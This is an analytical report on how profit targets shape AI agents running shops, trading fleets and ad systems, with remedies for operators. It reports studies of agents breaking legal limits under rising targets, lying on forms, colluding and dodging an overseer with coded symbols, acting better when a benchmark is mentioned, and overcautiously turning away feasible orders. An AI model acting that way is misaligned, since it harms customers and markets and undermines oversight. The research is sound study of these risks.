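All eight models broke some rules. The share of their actions that did so ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. With only a performance goal, the rates ranged from 10.1% to 29.5%. Six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked for the violation. The limit on how much of a portfolio an agent could put into one asset was an exception. All eight models refused every time the user asked them to exceed it, but with only a return target, two models exceeded it in more than 90% of cases and two others in more than 30%. All eight would have scored perfectly on this rule in a safety test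 made up of improper requests.

These totals include violations with different causes, so they don't measure the effect of profit goals alone. GLM-5 had the best overall record but misused private data in 41.7% of its privacy cases, the worst rate of any model. An agent that looks at a client's transaction history without permission may not understand that it shouldn't. The clearest evidence that the profit goal matters comes from wage setting and platform sales, where violations were most common, averaging 35% and 46% across the seven larger models. In those jobs, the goal conflicts directly with a legal limit, since lower wages cut costs and higher prices raise revenue.

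Ling and colleagues then ran agents for 30 periods and let them remember earlier periods. The target became harder after every tenth period. A second set of runs was identical except that the target never changed. In the wage test, the final target was a labour cost of 2,200 yuan, but the minimum wage was 2,320 yuan, so no agent could meet the target legally.

| Average share of actions that broke the rule | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
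|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, rising target | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Portfolio, fixed target | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wages, rising target | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Wages, fixed target | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is some of the best evidence that an objective can cause misconduct, because only the target differed between the two sets of runs. The agents kept to the rules when they had the easier target. The workplace scenarios of Li and colleagues did not allow this comparison because they always included a demanding target.

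The agents could stay honest by paying the legal wage and missing the target, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 always did. But GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the portfolio limit in at least 90% of their actions once no legal trade could reach the target. In the one-off portfolio cases, each had broken a rule only 0.3% of the time, so an operator who relied on that test would have approved both for this work.

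Rising targets made no difference for seven of the eight models in platform sales, even though this was the worst scenario in the one-off cases. The models are also a mixed group, and some were already old when the paper came out in November 2026. Still, the jump from 0% to 87.5% came in a single step, so a manager who watches for a gradual increase in violations would notice too late. The operator should therefore check that an honest agent can reach the new target before raising it each time.

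An agent running a business that is losing money is under similar pressure. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents choose which memes to publish, some of which are harmful. All ten models chose the most harmful kind more often when their economic survival was at stake, by an average of 14.8 percentage points over 98 cases. The paper's explanation is that models expect edgy content to be profitable, so they choose it when they need money. Under pressure, the most advanced models also mentioned the harm in their reasoning far less often. An operator who monitored only the reasoning might therefore have thought the agents were behaving better.

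That experiment involves only one type of choice, and a threat to survival is a stronger incentive than an ordinary bad quarter. But it suggests that an operator should watch a fleet's worst-performing shops most closely. A company that automatically closes or replaces unprofitable agents puts those agents under the most pressure.

It also matters whether an agent's financial target is revenue or profit. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers over 90 days, and gives both roasters a revenue target to see whether they misbehave. The concern is that they might inflate their sales by trading in circles, as human firms sometimes do. If two roasters sell the same $1,000 of beans back and forth ten times, each records $10,000 in revenue and neither makes a profit. Because these trades don't increase profit, there is good reason to prefer a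 profit target when an agent can choose its own customers.

### Shops with real money

The first real shops had almost the opposite problem. The agent in Project Vend, the shop in Anthropic's office, was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it lost money mostly by being generous. Besides giving discounts and selling metal cubes below cost, Anthropic says, it charged $3.00 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and it continued after a customer pointed this out. It agreed that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were staff and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

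Some of the agent's errors had nothing to do with pursuing profit, and a more detailed objective wouldn't have prevented them. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On March 31, 2025, it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. For the second phase, Anthropic improved the agent's web search and browser.

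Other early shops did no better. Andon Labs put seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that tended to prioritize pleasing customers and made more than $14,000 in sales with no meaningful profit. A shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom also lost money.

We can't conclude from these shops that the dishonesty in Vending-Bench is an artefact of the simulation, because most of their agents were much older models and their customers were unusual. The customers chatted with the agent on their office messaging system, and in Anthropic's office they immediately tried to get it to misbehave. A model trained to be helpful may be less likely to refuse a refund to someone who keeps arguing than to ignore an email.

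Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, is a newer test that used current models and real customers. Three models each devised and started five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and email, and could create more agents to help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the rules that limited how the agents could pursue profit. They couldn't send unsolicited sales messages, had to make refunds easy, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

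All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, having spent only $65 per business on advertising. It turned away customers over the delivery rule, including one who wanted an actor to play Santa, even though an actor was available within the 24 hours. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten every business in the test. Over 77 hours, profit mostly reflects how little an agent spends, so it is a poor measure of how well the agent builds a company. Vending-Bench avoids this problem by charging a daily fee and covering a full year.

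Claude Fable 5.2 was closer to success than the ranking suggests. It turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in around 26 sales and $1,650, nearly covering its total spending of about $1,710. This comparison leaves out the cost of delivering the extra orders and of running the model.

The models again behaved differently. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, and GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't even accept a website's terms of service for the business. Neon's approach let it finish tasks that the others passed to a person, and a manager would notice that advantage well before the false dates.

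### How much of this carries over

Making a profit in a simulation doesn't guarantee making one in a real business. Claude Fable 5.2 made over $9,000 from a simulated vending machine but lost money in all five of its real businesses in MMM-Bench. The vending agent had a location, a product that people already buy, and a year to sell it, while the agents in MMM-Bench had three days to find something to sell and someone to buy it.

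Simulated misconduct is harder to judge. A simulated customer can't dispute a card payment or leave a bad review, and a simulated supplier can't sue, so cheating is probably more profitable in Vending-Bench than in a real business. That would make the results too pessimistic. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in a real job. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper behind Vending-Bench, and that on a different task its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark. MMM-Bench can't settle the question because twelve sales are far too few to show how an agent treats unhappy customers.

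For now, the simulations are most useful as a list of things to prevent. Refunds are the easiest to deal with, because the operator can handle them without the agent. A fixed rule could pay every claim below $5 from an account that doesn't affect the agent's score. Judging by GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds, this might cost about $100 a year per machine. Software could also check any price that the agent attributes to another supplier against the invoices and quotes on file, and hold the email if they don't match. It could check deliveries against payments too, which would catch both the duplicate shipments and the unpaid goods.

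Written rules are worth adding, though there is little evidence that they work in this setting. TechRepublic recommends telling agents not to make false claims, coordinate prices or refuse valid refunds. It cites a test of AI managers in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behavior in every model. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Vending-Bench results with and without TechRepublic's three rules in the instructions.

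An operator may not need an agent for the whole business. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave one agent 20 simulated vending machines to manage for 180 days, which is closer to a real fleet. Four of the five models earned less than a simple program that controlled stock by fixed rules. A company with many machines could leave restocking to a program like that and use an agent only to negotiate with suppliers, which involves few enough emails for someone to check.

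## Setting the goal of a trading fleet

A trading program's profit is easier to measure than a shop's, because every position has a market price and the operator can check the total many times a second. But much of the harm a trading fleet can do falls on other investors, and hardly any of it shows up in the program's profit, so an open profit goal is riskier than the ease of measurement suggests.

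### What the score leaves out

A typical score is expected profit after costs, minus a penalty for risk:

score = q × (expected price rise − cost per share) − ½ × k × q² × σ²

Here q is the number of shares held, σ is the standard deviation of the price change, and k is the firm's chosen measure of how much it dislikes risk. Suppose a program predicts that a share will rise by 5 cents, trading costs 1 cent per share, σ is $1 and k is 0.00001. The score is highest at 4,000 shares, where the expected profit is $160 and the penalty is $80. Without the penalty, the program would keep buying until its own orders pushed the price up.

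The penalty protects the firm but not the market. If σ doubles to $2, the best position falls to 1,000 shares, so the program sells 3,000 at once. That is prudent for one program, but if thousands of copies do it together, their selling makes the price even more volatile. The best position under the formula then falls again, and they all sell more.

The score also includes no penalty for breaking the ban on market manipulation. Suppose a program learns that placing a large buy order and then cancelling it lifts the price by 1 cent for a moment. Selling 2,000 shares in that moment earns an extra $20, all of which counts toward the score. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, includes a thought experiment in which agents learn such tricks although nobody trained them to manipulate the market. The study's first conclusion is that market integrity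 depends on human choices, especially the choice of a model's objective and constraints.

### Traders that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether programs rewarded only for their own trading profit would compete with each other. The programs used Q-learning, as did those in the pricing experiments.

In each period of the simulated market, a new asset trades once and then pays out its true value. The AI traders know that value in advance and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. Information-insensitive investors ignore news and buy more when the price is below its usual level, as a pension fund might when a hedge gets cheaper. A market maker sees the total orders from the AI traders and noise traders and sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the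 risk of mispricing the asset.

The AI traders' difficulty is that their own orders move the price against them. Suppose an asset is worth $10 more than usual, and every 1,000 shares bought raise its price by $1. The paper's formulas then give these results for two traders:

| Situation | Shares bought by each | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | $6.67 | $11,100 |
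| Both act as a cartel | 2,500 | $5.00 | $12,500 |
| One breaks ranks | 3,750 and 2,500 | $6.25 | $14,100 and $9,400 |

As with prices in a shop, both traders earn more if they both trade less, but each is tempted to cheat. A perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than two competitors here, compared with about 51% more in the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues used. Trading less also makes the price less accurate, leaving it $5 short of the true value instead of $3.33.

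In the main experiment, two traders chose from 15 order sizes. Each knew the asset's current value and the last period's price and value. There were 1,000 sessions for each set of market conditions. A session ended only when neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. Hedge funds often do this kind of training in simulated markets before they trade with real money.

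The traders earned more than they would have under competition at every level of noise. When there was little noise and there were many information-insensitive investors, they did so by punishing each other. The profit gain was about 75%, which in this market means profits about 10% above the competitive level. In a further test, an unexpected outside order moved the price as if one of the traders had cheated. An order equal to 0.25% of a trader's usual order had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made both traders switch to aggressive trading in the next period, by similar amounts, and the effect lasted about two periods.

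Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. The traders can't see each other's orders, so they treat a big enough price move as a sign of cheating, even when nobody has cheated. When the researchers removed the last price from the traders' memory, the profit gain fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the punishments kept profits high.

When there is a lot of noise, or there are few information-insensitive investors, a trader can't learn enough from the price about the other's orders for this to work. When Dou and colleagues forced one trader to place a larger order for a single period, the other didn't react. Yet both earned more than they would have by competing. The researchers trace this to a bias in how the programs learn, which they call "artificial stupidity".

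Suppose a large order earns 11 on average and a small one earns 10. After some bad luck, the program's estimate for the large order drops to 8. It switches to small orders and, once it has stopped exploring, never corrects the estimate. After good luck the estimate might rise to 14, but then the program keeps placing large orders and the estimate drifts back to 11. Mistakes that make large orders look bad therefore tend to last longer than mistakes that make them look good. Large orders are also more exposed to noise, so bad luck affects them more. If both traders end up too cautious, each profits from the other's caution.

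In both cases, when the traders showed more restraint, the market was less liquid and prices reflected less of what they knew. Their profits came from the other investors. In the low-noise market, the two traders together earned about 108 per period, nearly all of it from the information-insensitive investors. Competing traders would still have earned roughly 98, because they too would have known the asset's value in advance.

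Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement, communication or intent in their abstract. This objection to the word is fair, particularly for the learning bias, which Dou and colleagues concede may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition. As with petrol prices, the right remedy depends on the cause. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory may prevent punishment but worsen the learning bias.

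Follow-up work suggests that programs able to plan ahead might do more damage. In slides for the European Central Bank's forum, Goldstein (2026) describes simulated traders that learned to buy together, creating a bubble, and then to sell together, causing a crash-like fall. These traders profit by moving the price, which is much closer to manipulation than holding back is.

### Language models in an auction

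Language model agents can coordinate more openly because they can write to each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers trade metal over 30 rounds of a double auction. Buyers posted bids, sellers posted asks, and a trade happened when a bid was at least as high as an ask. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. All the agents in the table below ran on GPT-4.1.

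The last column is a rough estimate, which divides the sellers' total profit by their average profit per lot.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't exchange messages | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Sellers can exchange messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
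| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

When sellers could message each other, they coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they sold about half as many lots and earned less. Agrawal and colleagues found that more collusion often meant less profit. The evidence for this is weak, because the margins of error on profit with and without messages overlap, and there were only ten sessions of each. The overseer also reduced both coordination and profit, which doesn't fit the pattern.

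Agrawal and colleagues treat any price above $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as above the competitive level. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 can clear the market. The sellers' messages and the differences between conditions are therefore better evidence of collusion than the price itself.

The CEO pressured the agents with a message saying that management was tracking the average price of their closed trades and would decommission any agent that didn't keep healthy margins. Average price is a poor proxy for profit, since an agent can raise it by refusing all but the most expensive sales, which is roughly what the sellers seem to have done. Their behavior looks at least as much like the effect of a badly chosen target as like collusion, and the threat of shutdown may have contributed to it.

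The overseer, another language model, read the sellers' messages. Once it found clear collusion, the sellers could send only five characters at a time. Some kept communicating with symbols such as "↓", which could be a suggestion to lower prices. The overseer still lowered the average price, but it had almost no effect when the CEO's message was also present. Adding monitoring without changing the target will probably not help an operator much.

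The choice of model also mattered. In sessions with a mix of buyers, GPT-4.1 sellers averaged $91.44 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers averaged $88.63, partly because the Claude sellers were more willing to compromise. Mixed groups of sellers averaged $89.37 and made the most profit, though again the margins of error overlap. Both models date from early 2025, so the ranking is of little use now.

### Two accidents with older programs

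On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. US regulators' joint report on this "flash crash" describes a program that a large investor used to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and traded them among themselves. This raised the volume without bringing in new long-term buyers, so the program sold faster. The regulators did not attribute the crash to algorithmic collusion, although Agrawal and colleagues mention the crash in a warning about that risk.

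The program had a fixed task and no profit goal. It used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, but this was misleading because other programs were producing the volume. Prosecutors later also blamed a London trader's fake orders, and researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributed. A five-second pause in futures trading was enough for prices to start recovering. US exchanges then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, and later price bands that block trades too far from the recent price.

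On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost around $460 million after mistakenly installing new code on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new code switched on an old function that kept sending orders after they had been filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The same thing would have happened under any objective.

A working position limit would have curbed Knight Capital's losses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to check orders against risk limits before sending them. In 2014 the SEC set standards for testing and monitoring the technology of exchanges and other central market systems, but these didn't cover ordinary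 brokers like Knight.

### Risk-taking after a loss

An instruction to maximise reward might also make an agent gamble. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* Six language models started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time. A player loses 10% of each bet on average, so the best choice is to stop immediately.

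With a fixed bet of $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rate ranged from 5% for Gemma-2-9B to 72% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Gemini-2.5-Flash was at 48%. Larger possible bets explain only part of this. In a separate test with LLaMA-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues added one freedom at a time:

| Who chose the bet | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
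| The researchers, $70 every round | 2% |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model, every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

The large increase came when the model could choose again after a loss. It usually stopped at its first loss when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could choose freely. Much of the difference is therefore in how long it kept playing.

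The evidence is mixed on whether telling models to maximise their balance leads to more bankruptcies. In a second game, where the models chose between a safe exit and three losing investments, this instruction left the bankruptcy rate at about 19%. Asking the models to set their own profit target raised the rate to about 36%, and they then raised the target during play in nearly half of the games. On the slot machine, the instruction to maximise the balance seemed to increase bankruptcies when the models could choose their bets. The models are small or old, and a trading agent with a real advantage should sometimes take a risk that these agents should have refused. Still, the results agree with the portfolio tests of Ling and colleagues, where a rising target led agents to break a limit they had kept before. A score without a target is probably safer than either kind of target.

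### Limits, risk terms and different models

Regulators have mostly left these choices to firms. In May 2026, the International Organisation of Securities Commissions published a toolkit that covers agents as well as older AI systems, but it is non-binding, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026). TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* reports that the Dutch regulator, AFM, wants firms' annual self-assessments to focus on AI, among other things. AFM also holds firms fully accountable for what their models do, including models that keep learning.

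A position limit is the simplest protection and should come first. In Lee and colleagues' investment game, bankruptcies rose from 5.8% to 46.5% when the fixed stake was raised from $10 to $70. The limit has to cover the whole fleet, because 1,000 copies that may each hold 4,000 shares can together hold 4 million shares of one company. A limit can reduce profit somewhat. In the two-trader example, a firm that caps itself at 2,500 shares earns $9,400 while its rival earns $14,100.

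A risk term in the score is more flexible than a hard limit, but its estimate of σ shouldn't jump with every burst of trading. Updating the estimate more slowly, or capping how fast the fleet can sell, reduces the chance that all the copies sell at once. A strong risk term can also produce behavior that looks like collusion. In Dou and colleagues' theory, traders who exaggerate the risk from noise trade less aggressively and earn more than they would if they competed, and a deliberate penalty of the same form should have the same effect.

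Loss limits matter most when something has already gone wrong. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so an automatic $5 million limit might have stopped the program within about 30 seconds. After a stop, the agent shouldn't be able to restart itself or choose a bigger position, given how the gambling models behaved after losses. The limit should cancel open orders and leave a person to decide what to do with the remaining shares, because selling them all immediately could deepen a crash. *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has called for a similar "kill switch".

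None of these limits would prevent the trick with the cancelled order, because it makes money from small positions at little risk. The operator could exclude from the score any profit a program makes just after cancelling a large order on the other side of the market. Then the score would at least not reward the program for learning the trick.

Using different models reduces the risk that a whole fleet makes the same mistake. Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office told Rogelberg that if a few suppliers dominate, many firms could buy or sell at the same time. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues write that identical algorithms make both kinds of restraint easier, though they aren't strictly necessary for either. They also suggest that no trader would upgrade to a better algorithm, since rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This is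 doubtful, because the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up. An operator can't choose its rivals' models, but it can vary the models, data and risk terms within its own fleet, then simulate a sudden rise in volatility to check that its models don't all sell together.

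## Setting the goal of an advertising system

An advertising system's score usually leaves out how the ads affect the people who see them. Advertisers pay for clicks or sales, so a deceptive ad can earn the platform as much as an honest one, and sometimes more.

### How a fraudulent ad wins the auction

As well as the bid and the predicted chance of a click, a typical ad auction takes quality into account:

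score = bid per click × predicted chance of a click × quality

Quality is a multiplier that falls when, for example, people hide or report the ad. The highest score wins, and in this simplified version the winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won. Suppose three advertisers want the same slot, all with a quality of 1:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted clicks per 1,000 views | Score per 1,000 views |
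|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam | $3.00 | 20 | 60 |
| Savings bank | $4.00 | 10 | 40 |
| Insurance firm | $2.50 | 10 | 25 |

The bank bids more, but the scam ad promises returns of 10% a week and gets twice as many clicks. The scam wins the auction and pays $2.00 a click, just enough to match the bank's score, and the platform earns $40 per 1,000 views.

If the platform suspects fraud but isn't certain, it can multiply the scam's score by a penalty:

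| Penalty multiplier | Winner | Price per click | Platform's revenue per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | Scam | $2.00 | $40 |
| 0.8 | Scam | $2.50 | $50 |
| 0.7 | Scam | $2.86 | $57 |
| 0.5 | Bank | $3.00 | $30 |
| 0 (ban) | Bank | $2.50 | $25 |

A strong penalty gives the slot to the bank, but a mild one leaves the scam in place and makes the scammer pay more. Software that chose the penalty to maximise revenue would set it just above two-thirds, where the scammer pays nearly its full bid and everyone still sees the scam. Bids vary in a real market, so the same penalty would remove the scam from some auctions and raise the scammer's price in others, and total revenue could rise or fall.

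A ban costs the platform $15 per 1,000 views, not the full $40, because the bank takes over the slot.

### The Meta documents

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses a penalty like this. The details come from a Reuters series, based on internal company documents, that began in November 2025 and is reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion ads a day that had clear signs of fraud.

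Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If Meta's only alternative were to do nothing, that threshold would make sense only if a wrongful ban did 19 times as much harm as a missed fraud. But Meta also charged likely scammers below the threshold more to win ad auctions. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said in tests over the following months, scam reports declined and advertising revenue fell slightly. If so, the penalty pushed out some scams, and Meta didn't profit from it overall.

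According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. That is about 1.5% of the revenue that Meta had linked to scams and banned goods, though the team could have removed somewhat more of it if honest ads had filled the empty slots. The limit also counted revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake.

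Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he didn't provide a corrected figure. He also said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. This is plausible, since Meta was also aiming to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would have been very hard under that limit.

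Stone added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Fewer reports don't necessarily mean fewer scam ads, because people may stop reporting if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam ads in April 2026, followed by California's Santa Clara County in May and Rhode Island in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Rhode Island wants Meta to give up its profits from the ads and accept a court-appointed monitor. In one of the scam-advertising cases, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content away from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

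### What the software did and what managers decided

Software that maximises response causes some of the harm directly. Meta's personalisation system showed more scam ads to people who had clicked on one, because it treated the click as a sign of interest. *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that people who had already been scammed were shown ads for fake help recovering their money. When Taiwan made Meta verify its advertisers, the system showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, which moved both the revenue and the harm there.

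The software also helped write ads. When a Reuters reporter created a test ad that promised a 10% weekly return, Meta's Advantage+ feature suggested ten variants, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The feature would have tested all the variants and spent the reporter's money on the most successful ones. This could happen without anyone at Meta intending it, and a system with the same goal could do it at any company.

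Managers set the 95% threshold and the number of chances an advertiser got. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes. Meta also decided not to verify all advertisers. It estimated that doing so would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers provides the clearest evidence that these decisions mattered. In the second half of 2024, a special enforcement team cut the share of that revenue coming from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. The advertisers may also have changed over that year, but it is hard to blame the ranking software for a problem that halved during enforcement and grew again afterward. Stone said that the team was always meant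 to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

A goal of maximising profit after fines wouldn't have solved the problem. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that carried a higher legal risk.

### Training a model to win customers

Language models can now write the ads as well, and a company can train them on what sells. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them and explained why. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches and, in one version, also on the customers' explanations. They did the same with election messages and social media posts. The customers,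 voters and readers were all GPT-4o mini playing different characters.

In the paper's summary, a 6.3% gain in sales comes with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. However, the two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures come from different models. The table therefore compares results from the same model and training method, using the training that included comments. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting the product or as disinformation.

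| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Qwen's social media posts are the most worrying result. In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post said 80. But Llama's posts became more accurate. Llama's 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be noise. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, it flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of them.

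El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age and income. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose more clearly, from 2.44% to 3.58%, while election disinformation didn't change on average. Training a model to win therefore often, but not always, makes it more deceptive, even when it has instructions to stay truthful.

The simulated customers predicted real people's choices well. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did. The comparisons don't show whether the false claims persuaded them. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Simulated customers never receive the product, so they can't return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that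 real users might penalise made-up claims. Their results are therefore more relevant to an advertiser that needs a single click than to a shop that depends on repeat customers.

Advantage+ does a similar kind of selection without retraining. It writes many versions of an ad and spends more on the ones that get a response.

### Bidding programs that settle on low bids

Advertisers' own bidding programs can also learn behavior their owners didn't ask for, and in this case the website selling the slot loses money. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidding the full value of the slot leaves no profit. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) explains that a rational bidder therefore bids somewhat less than the slot is worth to it. This is normal and doesn't require collusion.

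In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found that Q-learning programs bid much less than theory predicts in a first-price auction. Two programs competed for a slot worth 1 to each of them, choosing from 19 possible bids between 0.05 and 0.95. Each of the 1,000 runs lasted a million auctions. In theory, each program should keep outbidding the other until both bid 0.95. They reached that level in the second-price auction, but in the first-price auction the seller earned only 0.24 on average. Each bidder made an average profit of 0.38 per auction, instead of the 0.025 it would have made if both had bid 0.95.

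Suppose both programs are bidding 0.30 and one of them tries 0.60. In a second-price auction, it wins and pays 0.30, so lowering its bid again would gain it nothing. In a first-price auction, it pays 0.60 and eventually learns that 0.35 would also win. The other program is now losing, so it tries different bids until the two bids match again, probably at a low level. If they match at 0.35, each program earns 0.325 on average, down from 0.35 when both bid 0.30, and the bids tend to drift back down.

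These programs have no memory of earlier bids, so they can't deliberately punish a rival for bidding more. Either one could gain, at least for a while, by bidding slightly higher, so the low bids look more like a shared mistake than tacit collusion, although Banchio and Skrzypacz call the outcome tacitly collusive. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) also points out that their evidence comes from specific, identical programs.

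The simple remedy is for the auctioneer to reveal the lowest bid that would have won. When it did, the programs could work out what every other bid would have earned, and bids returned to the competitive level. Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price, but the information helps only if the bidding software uses it.

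The evidence on language models is newer and more limited. Fish and colleagues report that their pricing results extend to first-price auctions. They again compared two prompts, one with a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and the other with a reminder that higher bids win more often. An advertiser could include either reminder without thinking about collusion.

A language model can also bid low out of habit. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), GPT-4o bid 82% to 88% of its value whether the winner paid the first-, second- or third-highest bid. It should have bid the full value in a second-price auction, so this habit would lose it some slots worth buying. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that copies of the same model tend to bid slightly alike without exchanging messages, while different models don't.

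An advertiser can check whether its agent bids too low by making it bid one step higher in a random sample of auctions and seeing whether profit rises there. An agency that bids for several competing advertisers should also keep their data and instructions separate, so that one program doesn't set all the bids.

### What to rank, forbid and count

The ranking formula should include the harm an ad is likely to do. Suppose one in 100 people who click on the investment scam loses $1,000. At 20 clicks per 1,000 views, the expected loss is $200 per 1,000 views. The platform could multiply this loss by the probability of fraud and subtract the result from the ad's score. At a 10% probability, the scam's score falls from 60 to 40, which ties with the bank. At 30%, the score is zero and the ad shouldn't run even if nobody else wants the slot. The estimate of harm will be rough, but even if the true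 loss were a third as large, the bank would win whenever the probability of fraud was above 30%, far below Meta's 95% threshold for a ban.

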